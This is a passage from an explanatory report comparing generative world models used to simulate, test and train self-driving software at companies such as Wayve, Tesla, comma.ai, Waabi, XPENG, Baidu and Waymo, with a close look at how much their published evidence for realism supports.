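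Seo and colleagues show a car slowing down after the simulated car cuts in front of it, and a crossing car stopping to let the simulated car through. They chose these examples themselves, but they also asked 25 people to judge 15 pairs of videos each from a pool of 119 pairs, for a total of 375 comparisons. Each pair had one video from BirdDreams and one from an OmniDreams model that had to predict traffic from camera video alone. In every pair, the simulated car departed from its recorded path. Both models received the same road map, because BirdDreams can otherwise invent roads outside the first picture.

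People found the traffic more realistic in the BirdDreams video in 57% of comparisons and in the OmniDreams video in 24%, and saw no difference in the rest. When they preferred one video, they marked what was wrong with the other. The most common fault in the OmniDreams videos was cars teleporting, sliding or passing through objects. In the BirdDreams videos, it was a failure to react, which people marked in 11% of all comparisons, nearly half of those that BirdDreams lost. The participants judged what looked realistic and had no recording of how drivers would have responded, so the test can't show that the reactions were correct.

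BirdDreams can also generate different outcomes from the same starting picture and the same path for the car. In one published pair of runs, the car hits another vehicle in one and avoids it in the other. A tester would have to repeat the scene many times and count the collisions, and the count would be useful only if the model generated each reaction about as often as real drivers react that way. Testers who need a cut-in at an exact distance can still give BirdDreams a complete diagram video to follow, but then the other car again follows a fixed path and can't react.

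## What have Wayve, Tesla and other Western companies built?

Wayve, a London company that develops driving software for carmakers, introduced its first driving world model in 2023 and its third in December 2025. It calls the series GAIA, short for Generative AI for Autonomy. Tesla, comma.ai and Waabi have also built simulators for their own driving software, but the companies use them differently and have published very different amounts of evidence.

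### From GAIA-1 to GAIA-2

*GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) applied the method behind language models to driving. The model turns video, text and the car's actions into tokens, and a transformer learns to predict the next token. A video diffusion network then turns the predicted tokens into pictures. The Decoder reported that the model has nine billion parameters and was trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London.

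GAIA-1 chose each token from a fixed set, as Genie 1 did, so a car that creeps forward a few centimetres may keep the same token, then appear to jump when the token changes. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tokens with continuous numbers, which made movement smoother, and generated the video by diffusion. It produces up to five matching camera views at 448 by 960 pixels. Its main network has 8.4 billion parameters, which makes it no larger than GAIA-1.

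Compression makes it practical for GAIA-2 to process video from five cameras. Its encoder reduces each patch of 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames from 24,576 colour values (32 × 32 × 8 × 3) to 64 numbers, a factor of 384. During training, the main network handles 48 frames from each of five cameras, or 240 pictures, as 12,600 compressed patches. Genie 1 needed about 14,400 tokens for 16 much smaller pictures. GAIA-2's encoder compresses each group of eight frames separately, but its decoder works on several groups together, which reduces flicker between groups.

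The network learns to remove noise in nearly the same way as OmniDreams does. Russell and colleagues trained it on mixtures of real video and noise. In 80% of cases, they drew the share of real video from a range centred on about 62%, so the network usually had a fairly clear picture to improve. In the other 20%, they centred the range on about 5%, which left almost nothing but noise, so the network had to work out the layout of the street and the direction of movement before it could add detail.

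Wayve trained GAIA-2 on about 25 million two-second clips recorded in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. They add up to nearly 13,900 hours, three times as much as GAIA-1 had. The researchers balanced combinations of conditions as well as single ones, so that the data would include enough snowy nights, for example, as well as enough snow and enough night driving. Three car models and two kinds of van made the recordings, with five or six cameras each, and Wayve moved the cameras several times over the years. This variety is useful because GAIA-2 receives the position and lens of every camera as an input, so it can generate the same kind of street as a sports car or a large van would record it. Wayve needs this ability because it supplies software to several carmakers.

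### What a tester can specify in GAIA-2

A tester using GAIA-2 can set the car's speed and the curvature of its path, place 3D boxes to mark other road users, and choose the country, weather, time of day, speed limit, lanes, crossings and traffic lights. GAIA-2 also accepts text, through CLIP, a separate network that relates pictures to descriptions. It can also take a scenario embedding, a row of numbers that one of Wayve's driving models produces to represent a real situation. GAIA-2 can use the embedding of one recorded overtaking manoeuvre to generate many similar manoeuvres on different streets.

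Curvature needed special treatment, because a motorway bend and a U-turn differ by a factor of about a hundred. Russell and colleagues rescale it, and speed too, with a logarithm:

symlog(y) = sign(y) × log(1 + s|y|) / log(1 + s|yₘₐₓ|)

Here y is the curvature, yₘₐₓ is its maximum (0.1 per metre, or a ten-metre radius), and s is 1,000. The formula gives a bend with a one-kilometre radius a value of 0.15. On a linear scale from 0 to 1, the same bend would get 0.01, which is hard to tell from the 0 of a straight road.

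During training, the researchers withheld each input 80% of the time, and all of them together 10% of the time, so the network learned to fill in whatever a tester leaves out. A tester can mark where a cyclist should appear in the picture without giving the distance, or give the distance but not the direction the cyclist faces. But GAIA-2 doesn't receive labels that identify the same object from one frame to the next, so if two white vans pass close together, the network has to infer which is which.

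When Russell and colleagues gave GAIA-2 only a speed profile in which the car starts from rest, it generated a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. People usually pull away because the light has changed, so the scene fits the action. The same tendency would be a serious fault when testing a driving policy, because if the policy set off at a red light, the simulator could turn the light green and hide the mistake. In the demonstration, though, the model had no earlier picture and had to generate the scene from the car's motion alone, whereas a tester can set the lights explicitly. The researchers don't report whether a light that is already red stays red when the car moves off.

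Other demonstrations start from real video. In one, the researchers made the car steer into oncoming traffic, and the oncoming vehicle swerved to avoid it. They specified only the steering, so GAIA-2 also generated the car's speed, and the car slowed down. Both responses look reasonable, but GAIA-2 must have had few similar recordings to learn from, because Wayve's drivers don't steer at other vehicles. Given high speed and sharp steering, GAIA-2 generated video of a car leaving the road for a field or a forest. The video is visually coherent, but it doesn't show how a real car would handle off the road.

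GAIA-2 can also edit recordings. It adds some noise to a real clip, then removes it under a different weather or lighting setting, producing the same drive in rain, at sunset or in snow. If a driving policy brakes for a pedestrian in the original but not in the night version, engineers have reason to suspect the lighting, since the pedestrian's movements haven't changed. Testers can also mask part of the picture and have the model insert a vehicle there.

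Closed-loop testing is more demanding for GAIA-2. For longer runs, the model keeps the latest 24 frames, about one second of video, and generates the next stretch from them. It uses 50 noise-removal steps, compared with two in OmniDreams, and Russell and colleagues write that generation at or near real time still takes a lot of computing. Only 20% of the model's training was on continuing earlier video, while 70% was on generating scenes from scratch and 10% on filling in masked areas. In the published runs, the researchers chose the car's actions, so no driving policy had to respond to what the model generated.

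To check whether vehicles appeared where the boxes put them, the researchers ran image-recognition software on the generated video and divided the area where box and vehicle overlapped by the total area they covered together. A perfect match scores 1, and a vehicle of the right size drawn a quarter of its width too far to one side scores 0.6. This score and others, computed on 1,024 generated samples, improved during training. The network's average error in estimating noise on recordings kept out of training best predicted which videos people preferred. All the paper's scores measure the video, so they don't show whether a policy would drive the same way in GAIA-2 as on a road.

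### GAIA-3 and the comparison with road tests

Wayve wants the GAIA models partly to simulate crashes that test drivers will almost never see. According to a report on GAIA-2 in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, there is one crash about every 535,000 miles in the United States, and only 0.064% of crashes involve a tree. That works out to one collision with a tree about every 836 million miles, more than four times the distance Waymo's whole fleet has covered without a driver.

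GAIA-3, which Wayve launched in December 2025, is meant mainly for testing. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that it has 15 billion parameters, a video encoder and decoder twice as large as its predecessor's, and ten times as much training data, drawn from several continents. That is about 139,000 hours if Wayve measures the data by duration. The larger model produces sharper images with steadier lighting and more detailed road signs.

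Wayve added three kinds of test. Engineers can generate dangerous variations of a situation, such as a near miss in which the car reacts later. They can transfer a scene to another vehicle's cameras, so that a van and a saloon face the same cyclist. They can also change a scene's appearance without changing its events, which would show whether a driving policy depends on good light.

According to James, early studies found that tests in GAIA-3 closely mirror real driving results. EVMagz attributes the finding of a closer match to early internal tests. This is the most important result in the announcement for a supplier that wants carmakers to accept simulated tests, but it is also the vaguest. Neither report includes a figure for the agreement or a description of what Wayve compared. The claim could mean that two versions of the software ranked in the same order in simulation and on the road,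 or that the software braked at nearly the same moment in both, which would be much stronger evidence.

GAIA-3 also cut the share of synthetic tests that Wayve rejects to a fifth of its previous level. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so the practical benefit is unclear. A fall from 50% to 10% would make the simulator far more practical, but a fall from 5% to 1% would hardly matter. Rejecting tests can also skew the set that remains. If a model draws crowded crossings badly and engineers throw those runs away, the remaining tests will contain too few crowded crossings, and the driving software will look safer than it is.

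Wayve works with Warwick Manufacturing Group, part of the University of Warwick, on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded British project to find out whether models such as GAIA-3 are good enough for safety evaluation.

### Tesla's neural world simulator

In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, presented what the company calls a neural world simulator at the International Conference on Computer Vision.

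Tesla's driving policy takes in camera video and produces an action. The simulator takes in recent video and the next action, and generates what all the car's cameras would record. Connecting the two networks gives a closed-loop simulation. Elluswamy said Tesla could use this to run new software through old situations and to add hazards to them, such as another vehicle cutting in.

Tesla's cars drive without lidar, so the simulator doesn't have to generate accurate distances as data. Distances in the images still have to be accurate and consistent across cameras. Because the simulator covers every camera, the policy can also see traffic behind the car, which the NVIDIA policies in the OmniDreams comparison could not.

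Tesla has an enormous amount of training data because its customers' cars record video along with the driver's steering and braking. But even millions of drivers rarely do what a faulty policy might do, such as accelerate towards a stationary lorry, and when they do something odd, the scene usually contains a reason for it. A simulator trained on these recordings could therefore have the same fault as GAIA-2 showed with the traffic light, generating a scene that explains the car's action instead of showing its consequences.

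Talks and demonstrations are the only public evidence for Tesla's simulator. They show that a network can generate long, convincing video from several cameras at once. Like Waymo's clips, they don't show how often the model fails, or whether the simulated car went where the policy steered it. A more informative demonstration would run the simulator twice from the same recorded moment, with the car braking in one run and continuing in the other. Viewers could then check whether the traffic lights kept the same timing in both runs and whether only drivers with a reason to react did so.

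### comma.ai: a policy trained in a generated world

comma.ai, a Californian company, sells a device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars. It uses its world model to train the driving policy, and has then put such policies on real roads.

Copying recorded driving is a poor way to learn steering because people keep near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of returning to it. When a policy trained this way drifts half a metre to the left, its camera images no longer resemble its training data, and its next error is likely to be larger. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a simulator, built by comma.ai from real human driving, in which the policy can make these errors during training. The simulator generates what the cameras would show after each mistake and supplies the action the policy should have taken.

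The paper compares two ways of doing this. A reprojective simulator takes a recorded image, estimates how far away everything in it is, and redraws it from the position the policy has steered to. This works well for small shifts, but larger ones leave gaps behind parked cars and other objects, much as in a splatted scene. These flaws grow as the car moves away from the recorded path, so during training a policy can learn to judge its position from them, even though they don't exist on a real road.

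The alternative is a diffusion world model, which generates the whole picture. It finds the right action using frames recorded later in the same drive. Suppose the policy has strayed half a metre left at 20 metres per second, and the recording shows the human driver in the middle of the lane three seconds later. The model can then work out a path from the car's wrong position to that point 60 metres ahead. The policy learns to produce a similar path from past frames alone, since it won't have later ones on the road.

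NVIDIA had to remove this dependence on later frames from OmniDreams, but comma.ai uses it deliberately. The method makes sense for lane keeping and would suit other decisions less well. If a policy turned into a side street, for example, the car should no longer end up where the recorded one did.

In comma.ai's own tests, policies trained in either simulator learned basic driving behaviour without hand-written driving rules. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* reports that they worked well enough on real cars to make useful driver-assistance products. This is better evidence than realistic video, because a policy trained on generated images then steered a car in real traffic.

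The road results also cover a fairly modest task. The policies controlled only the steering (speed control was still to come when the paper appeared), and a person behind the wheel remained responsible for the car, so the results don't show how the policies would perform alone. The older reprojective method produced usable policies too, so the results don't prove that a generative model was necessary. The paper's case for the world model is based on the limits of reprojection and the expectation that a learned simulator will keep improving with more data and computing power.

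### How realistic is Waabi World?

Waabi, a Toronto company that develops self-driving trucks, relies heavily on a simulator called Waabi World. It turns recorded drives into digital twins, which are 3D copies of real scenes, and produces camera and lidar data from them, so it is closer to reconstruction than GAIA-3 is. Engineers can change the traffic and see how the truck's software responds. Matt3r, a vendor that has compared several companies' tools on its blog, points out that starting from real scenes makes it easier to spot anything the simulator has invented, because every simulated object should have a counterpart in the recording.

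Waabi measures both the sensor data and the driving. For camera images it uses standard scores, including PSNR, which compares pixels, and FID, which compares the statistics of real and simulated pictures. For lidar, Matt3r lists the error in distance along each ray, the error in the strength of the reflection, and the hit rate, which is based on whether each pulse returns. The hit rate, unlike HelloWorld's average distance error, reflects a missing pedestrian, but only slightly. A lidar with 64 rows and 2,650 columns sends out about 170,000 pulses per sweep, and a pedestrian 80 metres away might reflect ten of them. Losing that person would lower the hit rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

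In March 2025 Waabi announced that its simulator, Waabi World, had reached 99.7% realism. To calculate this figure, Waabi drives a real truck through a situation, runs the same software through a digital twin of that situation, and measures how far apart the two paths are. The comparison is sensible because the paths should separate if the simulator gets something that affects driving wrong, such as brake lights, but not if it draws the clouds badly.

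However, a single percentage is hard to interpret. If the missing 0.3% is a share of the distance travelled, a truck that covers 30 metres in one second would end up 9 centimetres from its simulated double. If the gap kept growing at that rate, it would reach 90 centimetres after ten seconds. An error of that size along the road would hardly matter to a truck following at a normal distance, but a sideways error would take a truck 2.6 metres wide out of a 3.7-metre lane, which leaves only 55 centimetres on each side.

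The figure also depends on which situations it covers. On an empty motorway, a truck at a steady 30 metres per second will cover the same distance in almost any simulator, so enough driving of that kind could bring a simulator's average close to 100% even if it simulated emergency braking badly. A separate figure for sudden cut-ins and hard stops would be much more informative about safety. Still, Waabi has given a number for the comparison that Wayve describes only as close, and other companies could be asked for the same figure.

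Helm.ai also makes generative simulation tools for driving, but it takes a different approach to realism. Matt3r reports that it emphasises accurate labels for its synthetic scenes and relies on internal validation and human inspectors. Inspectors will notice obvious visual errors, such as a car with five wheels, but will probably miss small errors in motion, such as a car braking 10% too hard.

### Rivian brings a simulator in-house

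In October 2026 the American electric-car maker Rivian bought Third Dimension, a British startup with 15 employees, for an undisclosed price. Third Dimension's software turns real images and video into detailed 3D environments that engineers can alter. James Philbin, who runs Rivian's autonomy and AI division, said this lets the company recreate difficult situations and vary the conditions (Browning, 2026, *Rivian buys UK AI startup to develop self-driving technology*).

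Lambert (2026) reports in *Rivian buys startup to turn 400,000 daily clips into 3D sims* that customers who agree to share camera data send Rivian more than 400,000 clips a day, but few show anything unusual. If one clip in 10,000 did, Rivian would have 40 unusual clips a day. Turning each into a scene that engineers can vary a hundred times would give them 4,000 tests a day.

Rivian could have used NVIDIA's OmniDreams, whose code and weights are public, but it chose to buy Third Dimension and so gained a team as well as a simulator. The startup's chief executive, Tolga Kart, had worked on the Call of Duty games and then on simulation for Tesla's Autopilot. Co-founder Piotr Sokólski had spent four years building neural simulators at Wayve. When Third Dimension raised $7 million in 2024, it was also courting game studios, film-makers and the US military. Its whole staff now works for Philbin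 on Rivian's driving software, which is meant for both customers' cars and the robotaxis Rivian plans to build.

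## What have Chinese carmakers and self-driving companies built?

Li (2025) reported in *World models new driver for auto autonomy* that Chinese carmakers and technology companies are investing heavily in world models to improve how cars perceive, predict and act. The term covers simulators in data centres, predictors inside the car and networks that become driving policies. XPENG, an electric-car maker in Guangzhou, uses it for all three. Baidu, which runs China's largest robotaxi service, uses it for a simulator that it says can cover 100,000 kilometres a day.

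### What X-World generates

XPENG's simulator, X-World, generates video for seven cameras around the car at 12 frames per second, but not lidar data. Zheng, Li and colleagues (*X-World*, 2026) built it from WAN 2.2, a general video model with five billion parameters, much as Waymo started from Genie 3. The model's encoder reduces each patch of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames from 3,072 colour values to 48 numbers, a factor of 64. Wayve's GAIA-2 compresses video six times as much, which reduces the computation its main network needs but leaves less room for detail.

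A run normally starts from recorded video. The tester or the driving policy supplies the car's future motion as a series of speeds, path curvatures and body angles, such as the nose-down tilt under braking. Testers can also set the type and position of other road users, the lanes and road edges, the position and lens of each camera, and a text prompt for the weather, time of day or country. The network receives road users, road layout and text through separate branches, so that changing the weather to rain should not move a lane line.

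X-World doesn't require the boxes for other road users. If a tester supplies them, the test is repeatable but the traffic can't react, as when a tester gives BirdDreams a complete diagram video. Otherwise, X-World predicts the traffic itself.

XPENG trained X-World in two stages. The model first learned to generate clips of 81 frames, just under seven seconds, all at once in about 50 noise-removal steps. XPENG then used Self Forcing, as NVIDIA did for OmniDreams, to distil it into a model that generates video block by block in four steps. X-World keeps recent video in a fixed-size cache and discards the oldest part first, whereas OmniDreams always keeps the first frame of the run. If a simulated car in X-World returns to the street where it started, the cache may no longer hold any video of that street, and the model will have to invent its appearance again.

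As is common with driving data, the training data is mostly routine. The car was driving normally in 74.8% of it and standing still in 21.0%. Everything else, including hard acceleration, makes up the remaining 4.2%. Zheng and colleagues use such counts to decide what to collect next. They don't say how many hours of driving they used.

The researchers present only examples as results. In one, the simulated car starts from the same picture as the recorded car but turns left instead of right. In another, all seven views stay coherent for 24 seconds. The researchers say the model follows actions strictly, but unlike HelloWorld's developers, they don't report an error in metres. They also don't compare the simulation with a real drive.

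### Training and testing with X-World

XPENG uses X-World to test and train its driving policy, VLA 2.0. XPENG (2026) said in April that the simulator was already part of closed-loop testing, reinforcement learning and data generation, and that engineers had used it extensively before releasing VLA 2.0 to customers that month.

Zheng and colleagues show two tests. In the first, the recorded car waited behind a vehicle that turned out to be parked. The policy under test drives around it, and X-World generates the road beyond. In the second, the researchers insert a cyclist who darts out from behind a car, and the policy stops in time. For reinforcement learning, they focus on situations that VLA 2.0 handles badly, such as hidden pedestrians at junctions and hesitant lane changes in dense traffic.

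The third use is to prepare for other countries. With a prompt for Germany, X-World can redraw a Chinese recording with different scenery and road markings, which XPENG says reduces the need to collect data abroad. But in the published demonstration, the car and all other road users move exactly as they did in the original recording. The redrawn video may help a policy recognise European signs, but it can't show how German drivers merge.

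XPENG also says that its library of simulated scenarios grew from 30,000 to more than 500,000 in a year, and that its daily simulated testing is "equivalent to" 30 million kilometres of real driving. At an average of 40 kilometres per hour, that would take 750,000 hours of driving a day, which is about 31,000 simulated cars running in real time around the clock. Generating seven camera views for all of them would need an enormous data centre. The statement doesn't define "equivalent", so XPENG may be counting simulations without images, which need less computing power, or giving difficult kilometres extra weight.

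### Why XPENG added a virtual city

The first version of X-World changed details that should have stayed the same. According to Gasgoo's *XPENG Upgrades X-World With Virtual City and Real-Time Simulation* (2026), a bridge's piers could be in different places in two simulations of the same road. Changing the weather could also move the traffic lights and alter their timing. The piers probably moved because the layout described lanes, road edges and signs but not every structure beside the road. The traffic light changes are more worrying, because an engineer who adds rain to test whether a policy still stops at a red light needs the light to stay red.

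Such faults also spoil reinforcement learning. Suppose the policy tries two ways through a junction, and a bridge pier blocks its view in the first run but not in the second. If the second way scores better only because the view was clear, the policy may still learn to prefer it.

X-World 1.6, which XPENG released in November 2026, therefore takes the fixed parts of a scene from its users' recordings. Its Virtual City uses Gaussian splatting, point clouds and earlier video of the same place to keep buildings and roads fixed, and a diffusion network adds traffic, weather and light. The system also stores when each recording was made, so engineers can test several versions of the policy on a street as it was before, during or after six months of roadworks.

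This partly reverses the position XPENG took in the spring, when the company and its researchers presented X-World as the answer to the weaknesses of splatting. Splatting still can't reconstruct much where no customer has driven, so the generative part presumably has to fill those areas, and piers could move again there. Gasgoo's report contains no measurement of how consistent the new version is.

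The upgrade is also faster. XPENG says the simulator responds to a control input in 426 milliseconds, and people can now drive through a generated street with a steering wheel and pedals. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 6.4 metres in that time, which is acceptable for exploring a narrow street but awkward for judging an emergency stop. The delay doesn't affect a driving policy if the simulated clock pauses while the computer generates the response. But if part of the delay comes from generating video in blocks, as in OmniDreams, the policy will still react late in simulated time.

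XPENG reported that its earlier X-Cache method made X-World 2.6 to 2.7 times faster by skipping 71% of the blocks of computation in its network. Skipping that share would make the model 3.4 times faster if nothing else took any time.

### XPENG's other world models

X-Mind, which XPENG announced in June 2026, is a predictor that runs inside the car. In *XPENG unveils X-Mind framework to advance predictive AI for autonomous driving*, Monika (2026) describes it as a visual chain of thought, in which the car's software forms a picture of what is about to happen and a planner then chooses a path to suit it. If a van ahead is drifting towards the lane line, the predicted scene might show it across the line, and the planner can slow the car early.

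XPENG says its system makes its prediction before planning a path. This saves computing, but another vehicle's next move may depend on what the car does. A single forecast made in advance therefore relies on an assumption about the car's behaviour, whereas a system such as WoTE scores each candidate path separately.

WorldGPT, which XPENG presented in November, fits the other meaning of "world model", a network that becomes a driving policy. Gasgoo's *XPENG's WorldGPT aims to unify six types of embodiments* (2026) explains that the model learns in a data centre from cars, boats, drones, humanoids and two kinds of robot arm, and predicts both future video and the machine's next actions. XPENG then distils it into a smaller model for each machine. The company keeps the large model out of the car because its tasks conflict, and a network needs a lot of capacity to do them all. For example, recognising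 a cyclist means ignoring the pattern on their jacket, while predicting the next video frame means reproducing it.

XPENG says WorldGPT ranks first in four public driving evaluations and succeeds in 95.2% of attempts across 50 tasks with a single robot arm. These figures measure its skill at driving and handling objects, not whether the video it predicts would make a reliable test. XPENG has also called VLA 2.0, the policy that X-World tests, a "physical world model", as CarSifu's *Xpeng unveils new tech for AI, robotaxis, humanoid robots, flying cars* reported.

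### Li Auto, Xiaomi and Pony.ai

Li Auto, another carmaker, uses a world model as a simulator. KrASIA's *What exactly is a “world model” in smart driving?* reports that in 2025 the company proposed a model that simulates both the car and the traffic around it and scores the company's driving policy. An engineer quoted in the article says one reason for the new interest in simulators is that an end-to-end network has to be tested whole, with complete sensor data. When driving software consisted of separate modules, a team could test object recognition without running path planning.

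Xiaomi, whose researchers also worked on Genesis, has taken a similar approach to XPENG's Virtual City. Xiaomi Tech's *Xiaomi Auto Unveils Integrated Reconstruction‑Generation World Model Framework* describes a simulator that combines 3D reconstruction with a generative model to simulate events such as a wheel coming off or rocks falling on to the road. The project page *Autonomous Driving · World Model* describes a similar combination of a reconstruction module, WorldRec, and a generation module, WorldGen. Distillation cut WorldGen's noise-removal steps from 50 to four and made it about 12 times faster.

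Pony.ai, a robotaxi company, wants a simulator to help explain failures as well as produce them. Its chief technology officer argues in an essay for KrASIA that driving is hard because the car must predict what other road users intend while they predict what it will do. A record of a collision is therefore of limited use without an account of what the driving policy was planning to do. This matters even more in generated tests, where the simulator might have caused the crash by making the other driver behave absurdly.

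### Baidu's Apollo World

Baidu presented Apollo World in Shenzhen on 3 November 2026. It is a simulator for Apollo Go, the company's robotaxi service, and produces camera images and lidar data. Baidu says it already uses the system to train and test the software for its expansion abroad.

*AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how Apollo World runs in a loop with the driving policy. Apollo World takes the car's steering, accelerator and brake commands, predicts how the surrounding traffic will move, and generates the next camera and lidar data for the policy. Each vehicle and pedestrian is an AI agent with its own goals. In one demonstration, a neighbouring car merges if the robotaxi takes an elevated road, but may stop and wait if the robotaxi stays at ground level. Engineers can make the traffic denser or its drivers more aggressive.

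That last control is useful, but it makes the result depend on the setting. A policy that passes among polite drivers could fail among pushy ones, so a test for a new city is only informative if someone has matched the setting to how people drive there.

Apollo World can also simulate a complete robotaxi trip, from accepting the order to dropping off the passenger, with several virtual cars running in parallel. A complete trip can expose faults that a short clip misses, such as a car that changes lanes neatly but then can't get back for its turn. Drift also has far more time to build up over a complete trip. Lucia (2026) reports in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* that Baidu trained the model on more than a billion "high-value" frames. At ten frames a second, that would be about 28,000 hours, or much less if Baidu counts each camera's picture separately.

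### What the 100,000 kilometres count

Baidu's Apollo World can reportedly do up to 100,000 kilometres of virtual road testing a day. This is best read as a company figure, and as a maximum rather than an average. Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) attributes the "up to" figure to Baidu. 机器之心 credits unnamed people in the industry, while DoNews' *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (2026) says that Baidu disclosed the distance and cited an industry estimate of how much real road testing it equals.

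One day in Apollo World is estimated to equal about three years of testing by one real car with a safety driver. This assumes the real car drives only 91 kilometres a day. A car that averaged 25 kilometres per hour for eight hours a day would cover 200 kilometres, and would match Apollo World's daily distance in 500 days.

About 104 simulated cars running in real time all day at 40 kilometres per hour would cover 100,000 kilometres. That is believable for a system that generates camera and lidar data. XPENG reports 300 times that distance, so the two companies are almost certainly counting different things. By comparison, Waymo's driverless cars were covering about 900,000 kilometres on real roads every day in early 2026.

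Total distance is a poor measure of the testing's value. A simulator could cover 100,000 kilometres of empty ring road in a day without finding a fault, while testing a thousand versions of a child running into the road would add hardly any distance. The reports don't break the total down into new situations, repeats and ordinary driving.

### The argument that driverless services need this test

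Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) sets out the case that a company can't expand a fully driverless service without a world model. It follows a talk by Liang Wang, chief architect of Baidu's driving group, who said a world model should be used to assess safety, not to produce videos.

The argument starts with replay, where recorded traffic can't react when the new software drives differently. Road testing avoids this problem but costs too much. Ze Yang, who leads Baidu's world-model team, said each new version drives an average of more than 700,000 kilometres with a safety operator, without meeting a dangerous situation, before it carries passengers. New cities need further testing. Testers also can't ask people to recreate some cases, such as one Liang Wang presented in which a couple argue and lie down in a robotaxi's blind spot.

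The formula that Kalra and Paddock used supports the argument better than Gasgoo's comparison of the 700,000 kilometres with 18 trips around the equator. If a car drives 700,000 kilometres without a dangerous situation, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that such situations arise less than once in about 234,000 kilometres. A large fleet covers that distance in a day, so even a very expensive road test can miss faults that will appear soon after release.

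This is a good reason to want a simulator that reacts. As evidence that Apollo World is accurate enough to test driving software, though, the coverage relies on Baidu's operating record. *Baidu Unveils Apollo World* (Sia, 2026) gives the company's figures of 28 cities, more than 23 million rides and over 240 million kilometres without a driver. That record gives Baidu plenty of real events to build tests from, but it doesn't show that simulated traffic behaves like the traffic in those events.

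Other software may also account for most of the record. Baidu wants Apollo World mainly for its end-to-end driving system, which has driven just over a million kilometres without a driver, according to 东方财富网's *百度首次披露Apollo World世界模型 提出“2+3”世界模型判定标尺* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. That is less than 1% of the service's driverless total.

Baidu has proposed its own standard for judging world models. To qualify, a model must predict the future from the past, and its simulated world must respond to actions. It is then judged on physical accuracy, consistency over long runs and speed of response. Sia's account of physical accuracy includes whether skills learned in simulation still work on the road, which is the right criterion for a simulator used to test driving systems. At the launch, Baidu emphasised figures for distances, frames and rides, none of which measures whether those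 skills transfer.

Baidu is well placed to find out because every version of its software still goes through the 700,000 kilometres. The company could run each version through Apollo World first, record the faults, and then count how many of the faults that later appear on the road had already been recorded.

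## How does Waymo's model differ from the others, and do the differences matter?

The table compares Waymo's simulator with five others, as their developers have described them.

| | Waymo World Model | OmniDreams (NVIDIA) | GAIA-2 and GAIA-3 (Wayve) | Tesla's simulator | X-World (XPENG) | Apollo World (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | Genie 3 | Cosmos-Predict2.5 | GAIA-2: none reported; GAIA-3: undisclosed | Undisclosed | WAN 2.2 | Undisclosed |
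| **Sensors generated** | Cameras, lidar | One or four cameras | Up to five cameras (GAIA-2) | All the car's cameras | Seven cameras | Cameras, lidar |
| **Controls** | Driving inputs, scene layout, text | Path, scene layout, text, first picture | Speed, curvature, boxes, road features, text | Driving actions, added hazards | Speed, curvature, boxes, lanes, text | Steering, pedals, traffic density and aggression |
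| **Does other traffic react?** | Undisclosed | Only with a separate traffic model | Yes, unless a tester places it (GAIA-2) | Undisclosed | Yes, unless a tester places it | Yes |
| **Speed** | One version "real-time"; no figure | 68 frames per second with one camera; 105 with four, on 16 processors | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Responds in 426 milliseconds | Undisclosed |
| **Longest rollout shown** | Undisclosed | 20 seconds measured; minutes reported | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 24 seconds | Undisclosed |
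| **Use** | Testing, training | Testing | Mainly testing (GAIA-3) | Testing | Testing, training, making data | Testing, training |
| **Public material** | Blog post, clips | Paper, code, single-camera weights | GAIA-2 paper, GAIA-3 announcement | Talks, clips | Paper, blog posts | Demonstrations, company figures |

### Is it unusual to start from a general model?

Waymo wrote in its February post that most of the industry's simulation models learn from scratch, using only the road data that their developers collect. Three of the six simulators in the table, Waymo's, NVIDIA's and XPENG's, started instead from general video models, as did HelloWorld. GAIA-2 fits Waymo's description, as far as Wayve has reported, and Tesla and Baidu haven't said how theirs began.

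The timing slightly favours Waymo, since the papers on X-World and OmniDreams appeared one and four months after its post, but researchers had been adapting general models to driving for some time. *Vista* (2024) started from Stable Video Diffusion, which turns a still picture into a short video. A month before Waymo's announcement, Rahimi, Gerard and colleagues (2026) described such adaptation in *MAD* as promising but usually expensive. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) write in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* that most recent driving models start this way. Waymo's claim was therefore probably already out of date for published models, although companies may have unpublished simulators that learned only from road data.

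The kind of general model Waymo used is more distinctive. NVIDIA and XPENG had to retrain their starting models to generate video step by step, but Genie 3 already worked that way, which may have saved Waymo a lot of work. The abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Keynote #9 Genie 3* calls Genie 3 the first foundation world model to allow real-time interaction at 720p. Waymo's simulator may not be as fast, because generating several camera views and lidar takes more computing than generating a single view.

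### Lidar, controls and dashcam video

Waymo describes its lidar output as "unique to Waymo's hardware suite". This most likely means that the data matches Waymo's own sensors, since models from Baidu and Waabi also generate lidar, as do HelloWorld and Genesis. The survey by Kong and colleagues treats lidar generation as one of the field's three main branches, alongside video and occupancy grids, which divide space into small cubes and mark each as full or empty.

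Lidar is still uncommon among the simulators in the table, partly because not every company's cars need it. Tesla's software would have no use for it, but Waymo needs it because a simulator without lidar couldn't test software that relies on it.

Like Waymo's model, OmniDreams, GAIA-2 and X-World respond to the car's motion, a scene layout and text. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes finer control over the road than Waymo's model offers, with settings for bus lanes, cycle lanes, one-way streets and roundabouts.

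Waymo's model can convert dashcam video into matching camera and lidar data, which none of the other five companies has described doing. This could give Waymo a large supply of real events its own cars never encountered, if the side views and lidar distances the model adds are accurate enough.

### Does learning from general video help?

A general model can generate things that road recordings lack, such as elephants, but it is harder to show that this makes it a better driving simulator.

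Early results were mixed. Vista's developers found that Stable Video Diffusion made attractive pictures but implausible movement in traffic, and that it couldn't follow driving actions at all. *MagicDrive-V2* (2024) describes trying to start from Open-Sora 1.2, another general model. The pictures were worse and harder to control than those from the team's earlier driving model, so the team trained a new generator from scratch and concluded that high-resolution street video doesn't necessarily require general pretraining. But the team also replaced the video compression network, which it thought was the more serious problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

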